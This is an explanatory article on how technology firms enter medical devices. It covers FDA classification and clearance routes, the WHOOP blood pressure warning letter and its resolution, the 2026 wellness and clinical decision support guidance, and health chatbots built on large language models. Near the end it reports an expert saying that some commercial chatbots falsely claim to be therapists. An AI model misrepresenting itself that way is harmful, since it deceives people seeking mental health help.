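# How large technology firms have entered medical devices, and what safety regulation asked of them

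## What makes a product a medical device, and how its rules differ from software practice

A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body other than by chemical action. Tongue depressors, pacemakers, blood glucose meters and some phone apps are all medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and a company needs the agency's permission to sell most devices that carry more than minimal risk.

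Since the late 2000s, Apple, Google, IBM and other technology companies have tried to enter medicine. They brought sensors, engineers and very large numbers of customers, along with the practice of releasing a product early and improving it while people use it. Device regulation instead requires proof before sale and a record of every later change.

### Intended use

Congress wrote the US definition into section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including a component or accessory, that meets at least one of three tests:

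- One of two official reference works, the National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopoeia, recognises it. This rarely matters for software.
- Its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease.
- Its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body, and it does not work chiefly through chemical action or by being metabolised. That condition separates devices from drugs.

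Congress has also excluded certain software functions from the definition.

Under the tests of intent, a product's classification depends on what it is sold for, whatever technology it uses. The optical sensor on the back of a watch, for example, shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as the blood pulses. A company that sells it to runners for pacing themselves is probably selling a fitness gadget, while one that sells it for detecting heart disease is selling a medical device, even if both bought the sensor from the same supplier. This distinction is sensible because the danger comes from what people do with a reading. A runner who gets a wrong number runs a bit too fast, but a patient who gets one may decide not to see a doctor.

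A company cannot settle a product's intended use by declaring it in the terms of service. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, defines the term by the firm's "objective intent". Regulators can infer that intent from the firm's advertising and spoken statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, also lists as possible evidence claims that a firm never made public and internal company documents, which could include a product manager's planning memo. Intended use can change after a product is on the market, but the FDA will not find a new intended use for an authorised device solely because the maker knows that doctors use it in that way.

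### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The class depends on the device's risk, its intended use, and its indications for use, meaning the particular condition and patients named on the label. For example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and its label might narrow that to incisions in the cornea.

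A device's technology can affect its class. In *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, an undated set of FDA training slides, Kimberly Piermatteo gives the example of a manual stethoscope, which is in class I and needs no review before sale, and an electronic one, which is in class II and does. The slides also give the share of devices in each class and list 3% as unclassified.

| Class | Risk | Controls | Usual route to market | Share of devices |
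| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Lowest | General | Mostly exempt from review | 35% |
| II | Moderate | General and special | 510(k), or De Novo for a new type | 53% |
| III | Highest | General, plus premarket approval | PMA | 9% |

General controls are the baseline duties of every device maker, such as registering with the FDA and labelling products truthfully. Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of class II device, such as a performance standard or a particular kind of test data, and they bind every later maker of that type. One rule in the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* particularly affects technology companies: a device of a type that nobody marketed before the 1976 device law automatically falls into class III, however harmless it is.

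Most class II devices reach the market by **510(k) clearance**, for which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must submit data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, and the company may not sell the device until it receives the clearance letter.

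The **De Novo** route is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate and would otherwise automatically be class III. Reviewers judge the device by itself, which the NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) calls a "standalone determination". If they grant the request, they create a new device type with its own special controls, and competitors can then use the product as a predicate. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, according to its *De Novo Classification Request*, but the clock stops for up to 180 days while a company answers a request for more information, so a decision 330 days after filing can still meet the goal.

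**Premarket approval (PMA)** is for class III devices, including those that sustain life or could do serious harm if they fail. The company must supply enough valid scientific evidence that its own device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on equivalence to an older product. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes applications with laboratory studies and clinical investigations, including tables of data from every subject.

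### Duties after clearance

A manufacturer with permission to sell a device must also run a quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its devices. A new version of the US rule took effect on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, it adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and lets inspectors read internal audits, which the old rule had shielded from them. The text of the rule, the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires design controls, the record linking user needs to specifications and tests, even for low-risk (class I) devices if software automates them.

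The same rule covers complaints. When a company must investigate a customer's report of a possible failure, it has to record who complained, when, about what, and what it did in response. Under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, a manufacturer must also tell the FDA within 30 calendar days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The 30 days run from the day the company learns of the event "from any source", which would include an email to customer support.

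Under the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a recall can be a correction that leaves the product where it is, so a software update may qualify. A company that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it within 10 working days. The FDA numbers recalls in the reverse order from devices, so class I means the highest risk for a recall but the lowest for a device.

### Europe

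The European Union has no central agency that clears devices as the FDA does. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own product, declaring that it meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation. For most of the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer's own assessment is enough. For the others, it must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, typically a private company that a national authority has designated to audit manufacturers and examine their technical files. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, but there are too few of them. Elaine Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames the shortage for backlogs and unpredictable delays. Nuclear medicine specialists support the regulation in general, but complained in the EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that certification is too complex,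 slow and expensive, particularly for software. The European Commission proposed a reform on 16 December 2025. Its changes include looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification, according to Marcelo Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

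### How software companies work

A web company with a new idea usually builds a minimum viable product, the smallest version that real customers can use, and releases it to find out whether anybody wants it. If they do, the team improves it through frequent releases, which in large services can happen many times a day. To choose between designs, the team runs live experiments called A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, mostly without knowing it, and keeps the version that does better. When something breaks, engineers find the fault through error logs and complaints, then fix it. The best-known slogan for this approach, "move fast and break things", came from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and began as an internal motto for the company's developers.

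Releasing small changes quickly and testing them on users is a reasonable way to build a photo-sharing site. Nobody can reliably predict which features people will like, so a team could waste a year perfecting the specification of one that nobody wants. Small releases are also safer than big ones, because engineers can see which change caused a fault and undo it. A careful team first sends a change to perhaps one user in a hundred. If the page fails to load, the team knows within minutes and restores the old version, and the only harm is that some users were annoyed. The method is also more rigorous than much of medicine in one respect, because an A/B test is a randomised experiment, often with far more participants than a clinical trial.

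These software practices depend on errors being quick to notice and easy to reverse, and errors in a diagnostic product may be neither. If an app fails to detect a dangerous heart rhythm, nothing crashes and no alert reaches the engineers. The user gets no warning and so has no reason to complain. The first sign of the fault may be a stroke months later, which the patient may never connect with the app, and restoring last week's code cannot undo the stroke. Device makers developed their habits on products such as pacemakers, where replacing a faulty part can mean another operation. For them, a year of testing is a smaller burden than that, and they use detailed records to find out which patients have the faulty units.

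### One new claim in a heart-rate app

Suppose a company sells an app that reads the pulse from a watch and displays it during exercise. The app makes no claims about disease, so it is a general wellness product, a low-risk category for which the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules. The team releases a new version every week. Then an engineer notices that the gaps between heartbeats, which the app already records, are erratic in some users. This can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, an arrhythmia that raises the risk of stroke. The team adds a message telling these users, "You may have atrial fibrillation." The new feature uses the same sensor and took a day or two to code.

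The message is a claim about diagnosing a disease, so the function behind it is now a medical device, and the company cannot release it until the FDA authorises it. Apple already has permission for a similar feature on its watch, which may serve as a predicate for a 510(k). The company still needs data on how often its warning is right, which means testing it on people whose heart rhythm has been established by doctors through other means. It also needs design records for code written years ago for joggers. *Making the leap from consumer electronics to medical devices* (2023), an opinion piece from Medical Device Network, argues that companies adding a medical feature to a finished product are at a "severe disadvantage" for reasons like these, though it offers no figures.

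Device rules also change the team's routine. Before clearance, an A/B test of two warning thresholds would probably count as a clinical investigation, which has its own FDA rules. After clearance, moving the threshold is a design change. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* also counts every bug fix or "hot patch" as a design change, and a change that significantly affects clinical performance may need a new 510(k). If a customer writes in to say that the app gave no warning before a stroke, the company may have to report the case within 30 days, where previously the support desk would have handled it.

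The company could have got into this position without writing any code. If it had advertised the existing pulse graph as a way to catch atrial fibrillation early, the advertisement alone could have changed the intended use.

Suppose the company gets its clearance, and an engineer then finds that the app misses arrhythmias in people who wear the watch loosely. She has a fix by the evening. A web team would release it that night, but this team must test and document it first. If the fix needs a new 510(k), users could go without it for months while the known fault remains. In *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA acknowledged that the legal framework suits software badly and that safety sometimes requires rapid change. However, minor changes generally need no new submission, and a company correcting a dangerous fault may begin before the FDA has reviewed its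 recall plan. A hurried fix could also do harm, for example by sending thousands of healthy people to hospital with false alarms.

Some observers doubt that regulation is the main barrier to technology companies. The trade editor Sean Fenske (2021) had expected it to be, but came to think that the firms' poor grasp of medical risk and liability was the bigger problem. Medical Device Network puts more weight on incentives, arguing that a wellness feature sells just as well, so firms have little reason to take on the extra work of making a medical device. The heart-rate company could likewise delete the message, keep the graph, and go back to releasing every week.

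## Deciding whether a product is a medical device

The choice is less obvious for most firms than it was for the heart-rate company. In the United States, firms make it themselves, because they don't have to ask the FDA before selling a wellness product. A firm reads the agency's policy, concludes that its product qualifies as a wellness product, and starts selling it. If the FDA disagrees, the firm usually finds out after sales have begun.

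The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document revised on 6 January 2026, sets out the agency's policy on low-risk products that a firm intends only for general wellness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) describes two kinds of legal protection for these products. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded it from the definition. Hardware with the same purpose may well be a device, and so may software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against them. The FDA can change that enforcement policy by reissuing the guidance, but only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

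### What a firm has to check

A firm deciding whether its product is a medical device starts with the claims it makes. A wellness claim may cover fitness, sleep, stress or weight without mentioning any disease. It may mention a chronic disease only in set wording, saying that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and only where medical opinion generally accepts the link. An app can therefore coach breathing exercises that may help people live well with migraine, but an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder is a medical device. Whether the claim is true hardly affects the decision. The FDA's examples of acceptable wellness claims include improving the flow of qi, and the agency notes that wellness status does not show that a product works.

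A product whose app draws a medical conclusion is a medical device however carefully the firm advertises it, so the firm also has to check what the app displays. To stay outside that category, a wearable that senses something through the skin may show numbers, ranges and trends, and may relate them to sleep, exercise or recovery. It may not name a disease, show a diagnostic threshold, tell the user to take a particular clinical step, or describe itself as medical grade. If its numbers look like the ones doctors use, the maker must have validated them.

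Risk is harder to judge. Under the guidance, a product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without regulatory controls. One of the FDA's examples is a glucose sensor with microscopic needles, sold to healthy people who want to know how meals affect them. The claims are acceptable, but the product is not low risk because the needles pierce the skin. None of these criteria deals directly with wrong readings, but a firm should still consider them, since they are the main way a wristband can hurt somebody and the FDA has treated them as a serious danger in at least one case.

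The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. This can identify regulated products that look harmless on the other criteria. External penile rigidity devices, for example, need no clearance before sale, but the FDA has written special controls for them and so does not count them as low risk. Blood pressure monitors also have their own device regulation, which is partly why the fitness company WHOOP got into trouble with the FDA.

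### WHOOP and the warning letter

WHOOP, based in Boston, sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights, which the user calibrates once with an ordinary cuff. According to WHOOP, the band then estimates blood pressure each morning from the heart rate, the variation in the time between heartbeats and the pattern of blood flow during sleep. The app shows both systolic and diastolic pressure. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, but it gave no figure for the error in its public defence of the feature.

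FDA officials met WHOOP on 15 and 27 May. The company argued in a letter on 2 June that the feature was not a device, and told the agency that it planned to keep selling it. On 14 July the FDA sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

The FDA mainly argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Doctors diagnose hypertension from the number, so a firm that intends people to learn the number intends the product for diagnosis, whatever it puts on the label. The agency pointed out that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned hypertension. It also saw no difference between a daily estimate with a range around it and a reading taken on the spot.

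The FDA also had evidence specific to WHOOP. The app showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP's website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the company had written that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. WHOOP told users not to rely on the feature for medical purposes, but the FDA replied that some people were using it to monitor their hypertension anyway, without saying how many. The FDA's worry was reasonable. In *WHOOP Update*, a thread on the company's own forum, a member on medication for high blood pressure wrote that they had hoped to take fewer manual readings.

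The FDA argued that the feature would not have been low risk even if it had been for wellness. A man with hypertension whose band reads too low might assume he is healthy. If his doctor then found high blood pressure, they might put it down to white coat hypertension, a rise caused by nervousness in a clinic, because his readings at home looked normal. He would go without treatment, and since hypertension often has no symptoms, he might have no other warning. The FDA listed stroke, heart attack, heart failure, kidney failure, cognitive decline and premature death as possible results. A wellness gadget could plausibly kill someone this way, but the FDA cited no case of this happening to a WHOOP user and no data on how far off the band's estimates were.

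The letter gave WHOOP fifteen business days to respond and mentioned seizure, an injunction and civil penalties as possible next steps.

### WHOOP's defence

WHOOP refused to withdraw the feature. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, it relied on the Cures Act exclusion and on its disclaimers, which tell members not to use the readings for medical decisions. It also compared blood pressure with heart rate and breathing rate, which wearables had long reported without clearance. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, complained on CNBC that the FDA accepted a wellness use for other body measurements but for some reason not for blood pressure, according to Morning Chalk Up's *WHOOP CEO Defends Blood Pressure Insights Despite FDA Warning* (2025).

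WHOOP also told its members that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The letter contained no finding on accuracy, but this was a weak defence because WHOOP had never submitted the feature for review.

In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the medical device consultant Blythe Karow (2026) criticised both sides. She called the FDA's theory a stretch, since by the same logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device for diagnosing obesity. She thought the objection to coloured gauges was absurd when fitness watches commonly show heart-rate zones in colour. She also noted that WHOOP had written "higher" blood pressure, which can mean higher than the wearer's usual level, and that the FDA seemed to have read it as "high". But she thought Ahmed relied too heavily on disclaimers, and that a feature which needs a medical device to calibrate it probably functions as one itself. She thought the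 phrase "medical-grade" did WHOOP the most damage, and that the dispute might have ended sooner if the company had offered in May to drop it.

In mid-August WHOOP was still refusing to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). On 16 September the FDA widened its warning to the whole industry. Its *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told the public to avoid any watch or ring that estimated blood pressure without authorisation, and said that such products were not low risk and fell outside the wellness policy.

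### The 2026 guidance and the end of the case

Less than four months later, the FDA reversed its position. Its revised guidance of 6 January 2026 allows a non-invasive wearable to report blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability as a wellness product if it keeps to the limits on claims and display. One new example, which closely resembles WHOOP's product, is a wristband for assessing activity and recovery that uses an optical sensor to report sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The FDA accepts such a wristband if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and does not imply a medical use.

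*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), from the law firm Covington, called this a "notable course correction". *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, from the law firm Honigman, described more continuity, because most of the examples had not changed since 2019. That is fair for the policy as a whole, but the policy on blood pressure changed almost completely. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* pointed out that the FDA issued the document as final, without first inviting public comment. The FDA issued it along with a companion guidance on software that supports clinical decisions.

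The FDA still regulates blood pressure monitors that firms sell for clinical use. Two wristbands with the same sensor and the same measurement error can therefore have different legal status if only one is sold for that use.

WHOOP's case ended on 17 June 2026 with a letter from FDA, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", citing the new guidance and the changes WHOOP had made. It said the decision did not cover other WHOOP products or further modifications of this one.

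The known changes are small. According to Karow, WHOOP had stopped describing the feature as medical or clinical grade by January, but seemed to have changed little else. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company later moved the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think the app was classifying blood pressure clinically. WHOOP also revised the labelling, and called its changes "purely visual" in a statement quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. If the changes were only visual, users are getting the same estimates the FDA considered too risky a year earlier.

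### What the guidance leaves unclear

The guidance does not mention colour coding, although the FDA had used WHOOP's coloured gauge as evidence against the company. At an online event for industry on 11 February, the FDA's *Town Hall* (2026), Aneesh Deoras, an official in the agency's cardiovascular devices office, said that notifications should not use colours or sounds to mark a result as abnormal. That advice arguably does not cover a gauge that the user chooses to open. WHOOP's solution was to move the boundaries on its gauge, so perhaps the FDA cares mainly about whether the zones match clinical categories, though it has not said so.

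The FDA used to treat an alert as evidence that a product was diagnostic. Cooley cites a 2021 warning letter to Owlet, which makes baby monitors, as an example. A wellness product may now suggest that the user see a health professional about an unusual reading if the message does not name a disease, call the result abnormal or give a clinical threshold. At the town hall, the FDA said an app could tell the user, "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days," and then suggest checking with a doctor if the result was unexpected.

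Doctors generally regard a resting heart rate above 100 beats per minute as too fast. A wellness app may send its message when the user's heart rate crosses 100, but it may not tell the user that 100 was the trigger unless the user chose that number. In *FDA Town Hall Sheds New Light on Updated General Wellness Policy*, the law firm Hogan Lovells asks about an app that teaches people the clinical guideline and then invites them to type in a threshold. Nobody seems to know whether that is allowed. The guidance also forbids ongoing alerts for managing a disease, but doesn't specify how often a message can recur before it counts as ongoing.

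Cooley noted an apparent contradiction in the guidance, which permits claims about living well with a chronic disease but forbids references to specific diseases. Deoras answered that products making the permitted claims do not sense anything in the body. A diet app may therefore mention high blood pressure, while a band that measures blood pressure may not.

The FDA has set no particular test or maximum error for validating these products' readings, so two firms could both claim validation and differ greatly in accuracy. The agency encourages firms to consider existing standards and publish their results, and says it may ask for a summary if they don't. Hogan Lovells doubts that the FDA has a clear way to ask, because it does not regulate these products.

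A firm that is unsure whether its product is a medical device can ask the FDA through its formal feedback process. The review takes 75 days, according to Hogan Lovells, and the staff who answer may not be the ones who wrote the wellness policy. A company used to weekly releases would find that a long wait for an opinion about a small feature.

### Two readings of the outcome

One reading is that the FDA overreached and then corrected itself. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), written by three lawyers days after the warning letter, called the agency's approach aggressive. Almost any body measurement helps to diagnose something, so a rule based on inherent association would have left little of Congress's exclusion. On this view, the new policy is a sensible fix that other firms can also use. According to the trade publication SGI Europe, the new test depends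 on intent and interface, whatever the product measures.

The other reading is that WHOOP sold an unauthorised device until the rule changed. The FDA had repeatedly told the company that it needed authorisation, and Ahmed later wrote, in a post quoted by SGB Media, that many experts had advised removing the feature as "the only path forward". WHOOP kept the feature on sale throughout. On 31 March 2026, with the warning letter still open, it announced $575 million in new investment at a valuation of $10.1 billion. More careful firms gained less. Aktiia, which makes a blood pressure wristband, went through FDA clearance, as did Apple for a feature that warns of possible hypertension. Samsung had offered blood pressure readings calibrated with a cuff on its watches in South Korea since 2020 but withheld them from American customers for years.

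Politics may also have played a part. Weeks before the warning letter, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, told Congress that he would like every American to use a wearable. According to Karow, WHOOP bypassed the agency and appealed to him directly. She had been fairly confident that this would fail and admits that she was wrong. The timing suggests that lobbying changed the policy but does not prove it. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, defended the change by saying that products that simply provide information do not need the agency's oversight.

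Both readings are partly right. "Inherently associated" was a poor test, and the FDA was right to drop it. But the new guidance does not refute the agency's warning about falsely low readings, which never depended on that test. The FDA now relies on validation, without setting a standard for it, and on limits to what a firm may say. A falsely low number misleads a person with hypertension just as much when the dial has new boundaries. WHOOP's conduct is also a risky model for other firms, because the FDA could have asked a court to stop the sales if the policy had stayed as it was in September 2025.

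### Earlier choices

Unlike WHOOP, 23andMe complied when the FDA objected to its product. The company sold a saliva kit that reported customers' genetic risk of various diseases, and in November 2013 the FDA sent a warning letter telling it to stop. The agency feared, among other things, that a false positive for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery. Within weeks, 23andMe stopped selling health reports to new customers but continued to sell ancestry reports. It could not realistically offer the health reports as a wellness product, because they had to name diseases, so it produced the evidence that the FDA wanted. In 2015 the agency authorised its carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease. The company lost more than three years of American sales of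 disease-risk reports, but it gained permission to name diseases to its customers.

In January 2018, before any public dispute, Nokia switched off the feature that set its Body Cardio bathroom scale apart from cheaper ones. The scale, which Nokia acquired when it bought the French company Withings, estimated how fast the pressure wave from each heartbeat travels along the arteries. The wave moves faster in stiff arteries, so its speed gives some idea of cardiovascular health. Nokia said the feature might need a different level of regulatory approval. It disabled the feature in scales that people had already bought and offered refunds.

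From 2020, Apple's Series 6 watch measured blood oxygen, which Apple sold as a wellness feature with a notice that the readings were not for medical use. The same watch had an electrocardiogram app that the FDA had authorised as a medical device. Since the FDA regulates oximeters for medical use, it could have argued that measuring blood oxygen is inherently associated with diagnosing lung disease. It brought no such case against Apple, whose serious trouble with the feature came from patents. The lack of a case lends some support to WHOOP's complaint that blood pressure got special treatment. In 2026, as Honigman notes, the FDA added blood oxygen to its example of a wellness product for exercise and hiking.

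Streams, an app from Google's London AI company DeepMind, alerted hospital doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. This is plainly a medical purpose, so DeepMind could not have argued that the app was a wellness product. Even so, DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust tried it out in London hospitals before registering it as a device with the UK regulator in 2016. Even a prototype may fall under device law when it is used in a hospital with real patients' results. The project became better known for its handling of patient data. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind some 1.6 million patients' records.

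### What a firm gains and gives up

A firm mainly gains time by staying on the wellness side. It can go straight to market, which affects its costs, launch dates and strategy, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). The FDA does not check whether the firm has registered, run a quality management system, met the cybersecurity rules for devices or reported injuries. Engineers can keep changing the product every week, although somebody should read each new screen and advertisement before release.

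In return, the firm gives up the most valuable claim it could make, because it may not say that a wellness band detects hypertension. Many people have the condition without knowing it, and a band that detected it could do a lot of good. If the band picks up a worrying pattern, the firm can only hint at it to the user. The firm also has no clearance to show to doctors, and its legal position depends on a policy that the FDA reversed once within four months and could reverse again.

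Users of wellness products also lose a safeguard, because the FDA does not require the makers of these products to follow its 30-day rule for reporting deaths and serious injuries. The agency may therefore never learn of the kind of errors it described to WHOOP.

WHOOP still gets some benefit from the medical features it sells alongside Blood Pressure Insights. *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's most expensive membership, at $359 a year, included the feature along with heart screening and atrial fibrillation detection. Americans can pay for that membership from tax-free health accounts. Karow had objected to the bundle in January because putting the feature next to FDA-cleared ones suggests to customers that it is a medical device, while WHOOP tells the FDA that it isn't.

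## Health products built on general-purpose AI models

WHOOP's band estimated blood pressure, so the company and the FDA could argue about what a blood pressure reading is for. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has no fixed function. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to reply to almost anything a person types, including requests to draft a wedding speech or explain a blood test.

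The intended use of a general-purpose chatbot is hard to determine. Under device law, intended use depends on the maker's intentions, but a chatbot's users choose its purpose with each message. Someone may start by asking for a low-salt recipe and end by asking whether to stop taking a medicine.

Testing is also harder. A reviewer can check a heart-rhythm feature against recordings that doctors have already labelled, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. The chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, and it sometimes gives false answers that read fluently. Its maker also replaces the underlying model, often more than once a year. A health company that builds on another firm's model may not control when it changes, so the law firm Katten expects that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

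### The exemption for clinical decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act also took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the device definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* go through the statutory criteria. The software must meet all four:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
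- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options was a device. Critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, complained that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington (2026). The FDA dropped the language about single answers in the version of 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets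 the other criteria.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this change significant "but also a bit confusing". Under both versions, software fails the test if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output or directive, and a single recommendation looks a lot like one. Like the policy on wellness hardware, the protection depends only on the FDA's choice not to enforce. The text may have changed again, since Chen (2026), who edits a guide to device regulation, dates a further revision to 29 January.

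### A tool for doctors and an app for patients

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant built on a language model. A doctor enters a pneumonia patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the assistant lists three suitable antibiotics with the guideline passage supporting each. The doctor can read the passages and choose, so the tool probably isn't a medical device. The training company CITI Program includes prioritised lists of treatment options among the FDA's examples of software functions that normally don't count as devices.

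The assistant could easily lose the exemption, for example by interpreting a chest X-ray that the doctor pastes in, because it would then be analysing a medical image. If it recommends only one antibiotic where guidelines accept several, the FDA's new leniency doesn't apply. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software may estimate a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event. This distinction makes sense because a doctor facing an emergency has little time to check the software's reasoning.

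Ordinary software has these functions only if somebody builds them, but a general-purpose model may already be able to perform all of them when the company licenses it. The company therefore has to build barriers to prevent the model from performing them.

The requirement for independent review is the hardest to apply. A language model can always produce an explanation, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor who follows a citation to a real guideline can still check the recommendation, which seems to be what Congress wanted. Busy doctors may not do so, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion over their own judgement, a habit called automation bias.

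An app that tells patients what their symptoms mean cannot use the exemption, however good its citations, because the exemption covers only software that advises health professionals. Falling outside the exemption doesn't by itself make the app a device. A medical encyclopedia can list chest pain as a possible sign of a heart attack without being a device, and the FDA has long declined to enforce device rules against simple symptom checkers, which take the user through a checklist, list possible conditions and say when to see a doctor. But an app that tells a man his chest pain is probably acid reflux, given his age and medication, is diagnosing him, and a company that sold it for that purpose would struggle to argue that it wasn't a device.

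A doctor has some chance of spotting a bad answer and a patient has much less, which is a decent reason to treat the two products differently. It is harder to defend leaving general chatbots out. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, so a specialised app whose maker may have tested it carefully on chest pain can face heavier rules than a general one whose maker made no promises.

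### How the large AI companies present their products

The large AI companies have mostly avoided the claims that would make their products medical devices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask for help understanding a test result or preparing for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. The company also sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals.

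Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in the same month. Its main customers are organisations such as hospitals and insurers, which can use it for paperwork like requests for an insurer to approve a treatment. American subscribers can also connect their own health records. Under Anthropic's usage policy, businesses that offer medical advice through Claude must have a qualified professional review that advice.

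Google offers MedGemma, a family of medical models that developers can download and adapt. The company warns that the models' outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment without further validation. A developer who turns MedGemma into a diagnostic product therefore takes on the regulatory work.

Microsoft sells doctors Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes from consultations, and offers consumers Copilot Health, which carries a disclaimer much like OpenAI's. It is also developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, the model draws on Mayo's clinical data and will be used there first.

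None of these products had FDA authorisation as a generative AI device by September 2026. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that month that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The FDA doesn't normally disclose pending applications, so it is harder to know whether any of the four companies has applied.

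The disclaimers may protect these companies less than they hope. The FDA gave WHOOP's disclaimer little weight, and inviting people to upload their medical records is stronger evidence of medical intent than offering an empty text box. Still, staying near the boundary of FDA regulation looks like the safer business decision for now. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig and that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work.

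### The FDA's advisers and the 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has twice taken these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the committee discussed how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. A public speaker from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, proposed that the FDA accept less evidence before sale in return for automated tests every night once a device is on the market.

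In written comments after the meeting, the device lobby group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

At the November 2025 meeting, on mental health, the FDA asked the committee to consider, among other things, a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. Much of the worry was about products used without a prescription. Experts at the meeting warned that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for support, according to MedTech Dive. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

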